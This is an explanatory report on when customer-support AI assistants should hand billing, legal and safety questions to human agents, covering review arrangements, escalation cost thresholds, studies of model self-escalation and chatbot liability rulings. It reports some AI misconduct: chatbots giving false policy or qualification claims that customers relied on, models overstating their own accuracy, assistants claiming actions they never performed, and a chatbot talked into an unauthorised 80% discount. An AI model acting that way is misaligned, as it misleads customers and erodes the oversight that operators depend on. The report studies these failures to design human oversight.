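# Sending high-risk customer questions from AI assistants to people: human-only routing, forced review and pausing

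## How AI assistants answer customers and where a person can take over

An AI assistant for customers is software that answers questions from an organisation's customers or users in ordinary sentences. It uses a language model, which composes text from patterns it learned in very large collections of writing. Banks, shops, software firms and government departments run such assistants in chat windows and apps, by email and by phone. Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has one for questions about undelivered bank cards and others for overdue loans and credit limits. The British government has one that answers from the government's published guidance.

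If an AI assistant wrongly describes how to export a report, the customer loses a few minutes. But if it refuses a refund that the customer is owed, lets a stranger into an account or plays down a safety fault, somebody can lose money or get hurt, and the organisation may have to answer for it in court. A high-risk topic is a class of question that carries this kind of risk. Some organisations give such topics, wholly or in part, to human agents, the employees who answer customers.

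This report uses an invented firm as its running example. The firm sells subscription software and receives 10,000 customer conversations a month. Of these, 1,200 are about billing, 600 are about account access, and 200 are about legal, security or safety matters. The other 8,000 are routine questions, such as how to add a colleague or where to find a setting. The figures are also invented, and are round numbers to make the calculations of risk, staffing and waiting time easy to follow.

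### The path of one message

Suppose a customer of this firm writes in the chat window: "You charged me twice this month. Please refund one payment."

Software checks each message before a language model composes a reply. The British assistant, GOV.UK Chat, rejects any question containing a string that looks like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published in October 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Commercial products check for more. In *The Fin AI Engine*, Intercom, a company that sells customer-service software, explains that the early steps of its assistant Fin filter out malicious and irrelevant messages and look for conditions, such as a complaint, that should start a fixed procedure. A router, the software that decides whether a message goes to the assistant or to a person, can also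 act at this stage.

Next the system has to establish who is writing. It can explain how refunds work to anyone, but should tell only the account holder what the account has paid. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe three layers underneath Nubank's assistants: identity checks, connections that carry out actions such as reissuing a card, and a log of every action. They advise building all three before writing instructions for the model.

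The system then looks for the relevant policy by searching a store of approved text for passages close in meaning to the question. It gives these passages to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. GOV.UK Chat's store holds roughly 100,000 web pages, split into about 700,000 pieces. For the double charge, the search should find the firm's refund policy. If it finds last year's version, the model will probably write a fluent answer based on last year's rules.

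The model then drafts a reply. At Nubank, it works from the policy text as well as general instructions, reply templates, running notes on the conversation, and step-by-step routines that the bank adapted from its human agents' operating procedures.

In practice, the model alternates between drafting a reply and calling account tools, which are small programs it can run. A typical support assistant has 5 to 15 of them, according to Gupta and colleagues. Handling the double charge requires at least two, one to read the list of payments and one to issue a refund. Models sometimes repeat a call when the first attempt fails or returns something unclear, so the Nubank team requires that every action tool be safe to run twice. Otherwise, a customer who complained about a double charge might be refunded twice. The team also tells the model to confirm an outcome only after the tool has reported success.

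Finally, the system checks the draft and sends it. GOV.UK Chat uses another language model to screen each answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and releases only the answers that pass.

A person can step in at several points along this path, judging only the customer's question before drafting or a proposed action at a tool call. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends letting actions that only read data run unattended, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for financial transactions and deletions. Intercom sells a version of this. Its *Procedures* (2026) describes a finance manager using the workplace chat program Slack to approve a refund, after which Fin continues the task. The manager approves the payment, but not necessarily the message telling the customer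 when the money will arrive.

A person can review the assistant's finished answer before it is sent or after the customer has read it. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, allows for late intervention in its design pattern *AI Mode Switcher*, which includes a way to return the system to its state before the AI's decision. This can reverse a change to a setting and sometimes a payment, but not the effects of a wrong answer that a customer has read and acted on.

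### Four arrangements for the same question

Suppose the search did find the old policy and, without human intervention, the model would tell the customer that the firm refunds duplicate charges only within seven days. The current policy has no such limit. What happens to this mistake depends on which of four arrangements the firm has chosen for billing.

Under human-only routing, a rule sends every billing question to a human agent, so the assistant gives no answer on the topic and never makes the mistake. *How to configure escalation rules*, from the marketing-software company Klaviyo, explains that its software tests the rules before it generates a reply, and that a match starts the handoff, the transfer of the conversation and its history to a person. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* describes a similar process for Fin, which by default posts a short message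 saying that a colleague will take over. The customer with the double charge reads that message, waits, and gets an answer from an agent who has looked at the payments.

Under human-only routing, the assistant can still ask the customer what happened, so that the human agent starts with the facts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that mainly questions customers in difficulty and directs them to the right people. In the developers' own evaluation, more than 90% of its handoffs were warranted, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff.

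With forced human review, the model still writes the seven-day sentence, but a person must approve the draft before the customer sees it. A reviewer who knows the current policy and reads carefully will catch the mistake. Otherwise, the customer receives the wrong answer with a person's approval. Fin has a function like this, "Ask for input", which holds the draft and shows it to a member of staff. In the web chat window, the customer later sees the reviewer's first name under the reply.

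Three settings decide whether "Ask for input" really amounts to forced review:

- The confidence threshold. Only at its highest level does Fin hold every draft. At lower levels, drafts that the software scores as confident go out unseen.
- The review cycle. When a reviewer supplies a correction and Fin rewrites the answer, the new version can go straight to the customer or back to the reviewer.
- The timeout. If nobody responds, Fin can wait, hand the conversation over, or send its latest draft anyway.

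A firm that chooses the last option has forced review only while its reviewers keep up with requests. AWS recommends normally blocking the action if an approval request goes unanswered.

In the third arrangement, the assistant answers billing questions like any others, and a person takes over when the customer asks. Fin transfers the conversation at once if the customer clearly asks for a human. It offers a transfer instead of making one if the customer types a bare word such as "agent", repeats the same point across three turns, or asks for a person immediately after Fin has introduced itself. The weakness is that a customer who reads a polite, confident statement about a seven-day limit, as in the example, has no particular reason to doubt it and may leave without the refund.

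Many assistants also have automatic triggers for transferring a conversation to a person. Nubank's assistant transfers it when the question falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in the draft is low. The last trigger requires an escalation threshold, which is the probability of being correct below which a question should go to a person. These triggers help with mistakes that the software can detect, but an answer based on an outdated policy page may not set off any of them.

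When answers are checked only after they are sent, a customer who receives a wrong answer is left with it until the check is finished. GOV.UK Chat uses this approach. Software monitors live use and flags possible safety and quality problems for human review, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Staff do not see answers before release. The "Human review" section of DSIT's record describes a check by the user, who receives links to the source pages and a reminder to verify the answer. This arrangement is easier to defend for GOV.UK Chat, which restates public guidance and makes no decisions and takes no actions on anyone's behalf, than for a service that handles payments. For the double charge, the firm would have to find the wrong answer in its logs, write to the customer and put things right.

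A firm can use different arrangements for different topics, such as human-only routing for billing and handoff on request for everything else.

### What makes a control interim

Most of these restrictions respond to a current weakness, such as a policy that keeps changing, a new tool or an assistant that nobody has tested on the topic. An interim control is a restriction with a stated cause, a named owner and a stated condition for lifting it. The example firm might send billing questions to human agents because its price plans changed in March. The head of billing support would own the rule, which would end once the new policy pages were live and the assistant had used them to answer an agreed set of test questions correctly. A pause, which switches off automated answers during an incident, is also an interim control.

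Intercom has used a rule like this on its own customers. In *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, Intercom's head of customer support, Declan Ivory, describes a period when pricing and billing changed often and the company did not trust Fin to be consistently accurate. It sent all such questions to people while it improved the written material, and eventually gave the topic back to Fin. Ivory recommends having one named owner for the rules and keeping a current list of the topics held back, including when to review each one. His account is evidence that a firm can run a temporary rule of this kind, but he gives no error rates from before or after, so it is hard to judge whether Intercom ended this one at the right time.

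Without such a list, a temporary rule can become permanent. In Intercom's training lesson *How to exclude topics and audiences from Fin*, the presenter suggests that a firm may not be ready for Fin to handle refunds yet, then builds a rule that hands over refund issues but doesn't record that it may be temporary. The settings Intercom lists are a name, conditions, an audience, channels and an action, with no field for a reason or an end date. Once the person who wrote the rule has changed jobs, a colleague cannot tell whether it was a temporary measure or a considered policy.

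Nothing forces a company to reconsider human-only routing, since customers still get answers, though they wait somewhat longer. Human-only routing also keeps the company from gathering evidence that might justify lifting it, because an assistant that never answers billing questions builds up no record on them. Forced review does build a record, because each approval or correction is a small test result. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a company that deliberately used such feedback. Its system learned from human operators' work and their feedback on its suggestions, then began to carry out selected steps unattended. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, operators' active time fell by 39%, with no loss of support quality by the developers' own measures.

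No published study appears to measure how often temporary support rules stay in place after the reason for them has ended, so the case for giving them owners and end dates is based on the reasoning above.

### Containment rate, and why firms want it high

Neglect keeps restrictions in place too long, while commercial pressure pushes companies to lift them too early. Most of that pressure comes from efforts to raise the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent. Decagon, which sells AI assistants for customer support, calls it the "north-star metric" for such systems.

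The measure is older than language models. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) examined the US Postal Service's automated telephone menus, which took more than 90 million calls in the 2020 financial year. The Postal Service aimed to contain 80% of calls, and its rate had risen from 62% in 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of the 2021 financial year. It wanted to save money on agents' time, since an additional call that stays in the menus costs nothing extra.

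The auditors found that the containment rate was overstated because the Postal Service counted every call that did not reach an agent as contained, even when the caller gave up in frustration. In most contained calls, the customer hung up before the closing message, and nobody knew how many of these callers had got what they wanted. The rate was 90% for calls about post office locations but often under 5% for calls that needed specialist staff. The auditors regarded the high transfer rate for specialist calls as a good sign, because it meant callers were reaching people more likely to help them.

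Nubank uses a stricter version of this measure, the self-service rate, which counts only needs that the automated system resolved. Gupta and colleagues note that even this rate usually trades off against customer satisfaction, because a firm can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people, which lowers its self-service rate. Their results suggest that doing so would help most in debt management, which they call the hardest domain. The debt-management assistant fell 23.6 points short of expert human agents on a standard satisfaction score, while the card-management assistant came within about one percentage point of them.

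Suppliers also have a financial stake in handoffs. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, this includes an "assumed resolution", in which the customer reads an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for further help. It earns nothing when a firm's general escalation rules send a billing question to a person, so it has a financial interest in its advice that firms keep these rules as narrow as possible. Intercom's stated reason is that most people accept an offer of a human agent even when Fin could have solved the problem. This is plausible, but Intercom publishes no figures for it alongside the advice.

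The escalation rate can also leave out human work. When an employee approves a Fin draft, the conversation stays with Fin, and Intercom reports it as escalated only if the reviewer takes it over. A firm whose staff check every billing reply could have the same escalation rate as one that checks none.

For the example firm, human-only routing on all three high-risk topics would send 2,000 conversations a month to human agents. A supplier charging Intercom's list price would lose at most $1,980 a month in fees. The routing would also cap the firm's containment rate at 80%, even if the assistant handled all 8,000 routine conversations without help. To reach a target of 85%, a support manager would have to give at least 500 of the 2,000 conversations back to the assistant, even if it had not become any better at handling them.

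## Deciding when an error costs more than a person's time

A firm can set its escalation threshold by comparing what it risks paying for an assistant's mistake with what it pays for a human agent's time to answer the question.

Suppose an agent at the example firm costs $32 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on a billing question. The handling cost, c, is then $8. Suppose also that the error cost, w, which is the average cost to the firm of a wrong billing answer, is $200, including compensation, correction work and cancellations.

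### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right. A right answer costs nothing extra and a wrong one costs w, so letting the assistant answer costs (1 − p) × w on average. Sending the question to a person costs c, if people never make mistakes. The person is cheaper when

c < (1 − p) × w

which is the same as

p < 1 − c/w.

If a person's time costs $8 per question and a wrong billing answer costs $200, the assistant should answer a billing question only when it is more than 96% likely to be right (1 − 8/200). That threshold rises to 99.6% for a legal question where a wrong answer costs $2,000, and falls to 20% for a question about where to find a setting, where a wrong answer costs $10. If a wrong answer costs less than $8, the assistant should always answer.

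Human agents would handle the firm's 1,200 monthly billing conversations for $9,600. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would get 120 of them wrong, at a cost of $24,000. At 98%, it would get 24 wrong, at a cost of $4,800. The two options cost the same at 96% accuracy.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the estimates of p are accurate. Estimates that are 3 points too high have the same effect as a threshold 3 points too low. The example firm would then let the assistant answer billing questions it had a 93% chance of getting right, accepting an expected loss of $14 on each to save $8.

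The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's cost model implies that the system should reject an input when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting it. That fixed cost corresponds to c.

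### When people also make mistakes

Human agents get some answers wrong, and the customer loses as much as if the assistant had made the mistake. If h is the human error rate, sending a question to a person costs c + h × w. The person is now cheaper only when

p < 1 − h − c/w.

If people get 2% of answers wrong (h) and a wrong answer costs $200 (w), the threshold for automating falls from 96% to 94%. The firm should automate more because spending $8 on a person's time no longer guarantees a correct answer.

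| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Threshold if people are always right | Threshold if people are wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 18% |
| $200 | 96% | 94% |
| $2,000 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| $20,000 | 99.96% | 97.96% |

In the right-hand column, the threshold approaches 98% as errors become more expensive, but never reaches it. When an error is very expensive, the handling cost hardly matters, and the firm should choose the assistant or a person according to which makes fewer mistakes. If the assistant were right 99% of the time on a topic and people were right 98% of the time, no error cost could justify sending those questions to people.

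Research on learning to defer accounts for the person's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or a human expert makes the prediction. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a version in which the penalty for deferring is a fixed amount plus a further amount whenever the expert is wrong, the same form as c + h × w. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches an equivalent threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one.

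The value of h has to be measured on the questions that the assistant would hand over. Agents who are wrong on 2% of all questions may be wrong on 10% of refund disputes, which would lower the threshold for those disputes to 86%. Handing over a question also cannot correct a mistake that the person would make too, as can happen when an agent reads the outdated refund policy that misled the assistant. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about a system that passes uncertain judgments from one AI model to another.

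### From one question to a whole topic

The formula requires a value of p for each question, but a firm usually has only a test result for a sample of questions on the topic. If that result does not show that accuracy exceeds the threshold, and the firm has no other way to tell safe questions from risky ones, the rule for single questions amounts to human-only routing, and the firm should send every question on the topic to a person.

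It is hard to show that an assistant meets a high accuracy threshold. An assistant that is right 97% of the time falls just short of the 97.6% needed when an error costs $2,000, yet it has about a one-in-five chance of answering 50 test questions without a mistake. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports 96–98% accuracy for its assistant's guardrails, which keep the assistant within permitted behaviour. That range includes 97.6%, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the assistant's answers. For the main operational measures, which included accuracy, the developers claim only that results exceeded 75–80%.

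A firm may also need a rule for the whole topic when one wrong policy statement can reach many customers. Suppose 300 of the example firm's billing conversations each month depend on its refund page. If the assistant makes separate mistakes in 2% of them, six customers a month get a wrong answer, at a cost of $1,200. Now suppose the assistant makes no such mistakes, but the page has a 2% chance of being out of date in any month. Nobody gets a wrong answer in most months, but when the page is out of date, all 300 customers do and the firm loses $60,000.

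The long-run average is $1,200 a month in both cases, so the formula gives the same threshold. The firm might reasonably treat the two cases differently, because it may be unable to absorb a $60,000 loss, and because 300 customers with the same wrong statement in writing can complain together, which could raise the cost of each error. Checking confidence question by question doesn't help, because each reply matches the page and so looks well supported. Somebody has to check the page, and until then it makes sense to hold back every question that depends on it. Human agents will do better only if they know about the policy change or notice that something is wrong.

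A topic should still be as narrow as the firm's measurements allow. Suppose 840 of the 1,200 billing conversations are requests for invoices, which the assistant gets right 99% of the time, and 360 are refund disputes, which it gets right 79% of the time. Its average is 93%, just below the 94% threshold. With people wrong 2% of the time, the monthly costs, including errors, are:

- $16,800 if the assistant answers everything;
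- $14,400 if people answer everything;
- $6,000 if people answer the refund disputes and the assistant answers the invoice requests.

In this case, the calculation supports Intercom's advice to keep such rules narrow. The saving depends on a router that can distinguish disputes from invoice requests, and on separate test results for each type of question.

### The argument for human-only routing

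The case for giving a topic entirely to people rests on four premises:

1. Wrong answers on the topic are costly.
2. Nobody has shown that the assistant is accurate enough for that cost.
3. People answer these questions better.
4. People are available in time.

The firm should send every question on the topic to a person if all four conditions hold, and reconsider the rule if any of them stops holding.

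A few expensive errors can easily raise the threshold for a whole topic. Suppose nine in ten wrong billing answers cost $20 and the tenth costs $1,820, for an average of $200. If the firm can recognise the expensive cases beforehand, perhaps by the size of the disputed payment, the threshold for the others drops to 58%. The cost of a wrong answer, w, is also usually a guess, and the threshold would be 82% if it were $50 and 96.4% if it were $500. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the harm depends on context, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

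This is a good objection to a category as broad as "billing". It is weaker for safety questions. A message about a warm battery may look trivial until something catches fire, so the firm often cannot tell in advance which errors would do little harm.

**The assistant's accuracy is unproven.** Few firms make a new employee prove 94% accuracy before answering customers, so requiring proof only from software looks like a double standard. It can also keep a good assistant out of use. A firm can compare the two fairly by giving people and the assistant the same sample of past questions and grading both sets of answers, without sending the assistant's drafts to customers.

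*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) offers a possible grading scheme. It counts a correct transfer to a human as a separate outcome, alongside success, partial success and failure, and it flags any conversation in which the assistant claims to have done something it never did. The objection is a strong reason to run such a test soon, but a weaker reason to let the assistant answer in the meantime, because one untested assistant can give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks, while a new employee's misunderstanding usually reaches only that employee's customers.

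The largest direct comparison only partly supports the premise that people do better. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, involving 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI system on standardised questions and take over when necessary, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves.

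On the standardised questions, the AI system shortened chats and substantially lowered customer ratings. It had little effect on how many customers came back about the same issue within seven days, so human agents do not seem to have been much better at solving the problem.

Neither measure shows whether an answer was correct, and customers rated only 17% of chats. The AI system was an early one that handled only routine work, less than a tenth of the volume, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or AI would better handle a disputed charge or a hijacked account. A firm that relies on this premise needs to measure its own agents' error rate, which may vary by topic, as customer satisfaction did at Nubank.

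**The formula assumes that people are available in time.** If they aren't, it should include the cost of waiting. If the delay costs the example firm or its customer another $6 per billing question, sending the question to a person costs $14, not counting human errors, and the threshold drops from 94% to 91%. If a stranger is emptying a customer's account, a few minutes' delay could cost more than everything else in the calculation, and an immediate automated instruction to freeze the account may be better than a perfect answer an hour later.

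In the Alibaba experiment, workers who took over because of a technical problem preserved the quality of service. When software called them in because the customer was already frustrated, they achieved less, sent fewer messages and were slower to look for information or offer a solution. The pay rules may have contributed, since a quality bonus applied to the chats that workers handled in full but apparently not to the ones they supervised. Even so, if a person will answer the question anyway, the evidence favours sending it to them at the start rather than waiting for the assistant to fail.

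Automating other chats can make people easier to reach. Workers who supervised the AI system gave more attention to the non-standard chats they still handled themselves, switching away from them less often. This supports letting the assistant answer the example firm's 8,000 routine questions while people take the 2,000 high-risk ones, if the firm has enough people to keep waits short.

Of the four premises, the one firms are most likely to assume without checking is probably that people do better than the assistant. Human-only routing is still the sensible starting point for a legal question when an error costs $2,000 and the assistant is untested. For billing questions, it should last only until the firm has measured the error rates of both its staff and the assistant.

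### Whether the model can decide for itself

A firm would not need a rule for the whole topic if the model could estimate its own chance of being right and pass doubtful questions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, using five datasets of recorded human decisions. The datasets covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments on Wikipedia, film preferences and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They kept the moral dilemmas as a separate check.

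In each test, the model first made a yes-or-no prediction, usually with the help of a signal, a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the signal to find each model's implicit threshold, the level at which it escalated half the time.

The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A firm that replaced one model with another from the same family could therefore change how many questions reach its staff without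 changing its rules.

The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Better instructions helped the models decide when to escalate. The researchers told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They then counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

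| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and error cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, error cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy in the signal, work out the expected cost and then choose. The model chose correctly almost every time, including on the film dataset, which they had left out of its training.

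Without the signal, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It had learned to use an accuracy estimate but not to produce one. At the example firm, an error costs 25 times as much as a person's time, so a model that put its accuracy at 75–85% would send every billing question to a person. This has the same result as human-only routing but is less reliable.

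These were yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and none involved customer support. A support assistant has to compose an answer, often from company documents, without being told how accurate it will be. Still, the results show that a firm that asks a model to escalate when unsure knows very little about when the model will actually escalate.

Tests of newer models had similar results, though they also come from other kinds of work. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how the scoring worked. For example, if declining to answer earns 75% of the mark, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. All four declined more often as the reward for declining rose. But when that reward was 75% or 90%, each scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

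*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, the researchers removed three to five essential facts or made them vague, and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated human. With all the facts supplied, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%, and GPT-5.4 solved 17%.

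The test is severe because missing a single gap makes the task impossible, but a support assistant can fail in the same way if it doesn't notice that the customer has two accounts. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its gains carried over between the two kinds of task, so the weakness may not be permanent. GPT-6, the stronger model in the study that used *JEV-as-a-Judge*, is more recent than any model in these escalation tests and may well do better.

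The wording of a prompt can also change how often an assistant declines to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied small open models and found that adding one line, which told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. A support manager who saw the jump might wrongly conclude that the assistant had become careful about risk, when it had only responded to the added line.

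The alternative is to keep the threshold outside the model. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, a second model estimates the chance that the first is right, and a separate rule compares the cost of an error with the cost of human review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a rule of this kind sent 23% of cases to GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy at about a third of the fee. A support department's fallback is people rather than another model, but the routing works the same way.

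An external rule still depends on an accurate estimate of p. Shaikh concludes that improving this estimate matters more than building a cleverer router, and that confident mistakes do the most damage. Moon set an external threshold using one collection of questions and applied it to another. At a 75% threshold, the rule did worse than declining every question. A firm that sets its confidence cut-off using delivery questions has no reason to assume it will work for refund questions.

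Some customer-service software already separates proposing a handoff to a person from deciding whether to make it. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can trigger a proposal, but whether the handoff happens depends on a fixed rule that counts clarifications and requests for a person. The example firm could let its assistant send a routine question to a person when its confidence is low, but not take back a question on a high-risk topic such as billing, however high its confidence.

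## Billing and legal questions

Even an assistant that cannot move money or change an account can cause losses on billing and legal questions, because customers may act on what it writes. A customer's message can also start a legal process, such as a billing dispute or a cancellation, even if the assistant treats the message as ordinary conversation.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns a chatbot answer that contradicted a page on the airline's website. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they sent in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

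Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that each reduced fare would be about CA$380. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the employee mentioned retroactive claims, and Moffatt had little reason to ask about them, since the chatbot had already answered that question. Moffatt bought two tickets for CA$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

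Moffatt claimed CA$880 at the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on and loses money by. The customer has to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
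- The company made the statement carelessly.
- The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt could not have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
- The customer lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for any static page.

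Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay CA$812.02, made up of CA$650.88 in damages, CA$36.14 in interest and CA$125 in tribunal fees. Refunding the difference when Moffatt first asked would have saved the airline the interest, the fees and the work of defending the claim.

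PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) converts the award to about US$570, nearly three times the cost the example firm assumes for an average wrong billing answer. Few customers would probably pursue a claim this far, so the award is a better guide to what one bad error can cost than to the average cost of an error.

The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and because it came from a small-claims tribunal, it carries little weight even as an example. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether suitable terms could protect a company. He also did not explain how much care would have been enough, and the airline gave him no information about how its chatbot worked. A firm that could show test results and a rule sending refund questions to people would have a better argument than Air Canada did, but this case doesn't establish that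 it would win.

### Rulings since Moffatt

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors work there as doctors. Its website chatbot had said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither held, and then offered an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. The chatbot made the error even though the company's own web texts had never made the claim, which both sides accepted, according to the judgment.

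Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court disagreed, partly because the company had corrected the problem so easily. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist qualifications and a filter that suppresses the German word for a specialist doctor. The court took these steps as proof that the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers. Other firms that can easily restrict what their assistants say about a topic will find it hard to argue that they lacked control.

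The court banned the false claims, set a fine of up to €250,000 for each future culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the association €260 plus interest. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The law firm DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States by the middle of June. In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the firm interprets the Canadian and German cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. Strict liability would go further than Moffatt, which based liability on a lack of care. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation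 and whether the harm was foreseeable.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, addressed chatbots in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce considers a company more likely to be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf or publishes the output without adequate oversight. The negligence may lie more in human decisions about design, testing and deployment than in the answer itself. On that view, deciding to let an untested assistant handle refund questions could itself be negligent. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement is guidance and not legally binding.

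### When an assistant makes a promise

Moffatt recovered money for relying on a false statement. A customer might instead try to hold the company to a promise, using the doctrine of apparent authority. This covers whatever the employer's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe an employee may do, whereas actual authority covers only what the employer has permitted. If a shop puts somebody behind the till but privately forbids discounts, a customer who receives 10% off may still be entitled to it.

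Suppose the example firm's assistant promises a departing customer a $600 refund that the policy doesn't allow. The customer pays $50 to close the account early because they expect the refund. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the customer would usually seek to recover the $50, whereas a claim based on apparent authority would be for the $600.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to support chatbots. A company gives its chatbot an official role and a branded window, and can test and supervise it, while customers cannot see what it is authorized to promise. The obvious objection is that firms would delay useful tools or overspend on legal compliance. Hinojosa replies that they could improve accuracy, state the chatbot's limits clearly and keep human review. The reply is reasonable, but applying apparent authority to chatbots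 remains a proposal. Moffatt, the article's main case, was decided on negligent misrepresentation and did not test apparent authority.

The customer's belief also has to be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a Reddit post from February 2026 about a small British business whose chatbot had no permission to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Someone who has bargained with a chatbot for an hour would struggle to claim they innocently believed it had the authority to agree. Someone who asks once about a refund and gets a clear yes has a much better claim.

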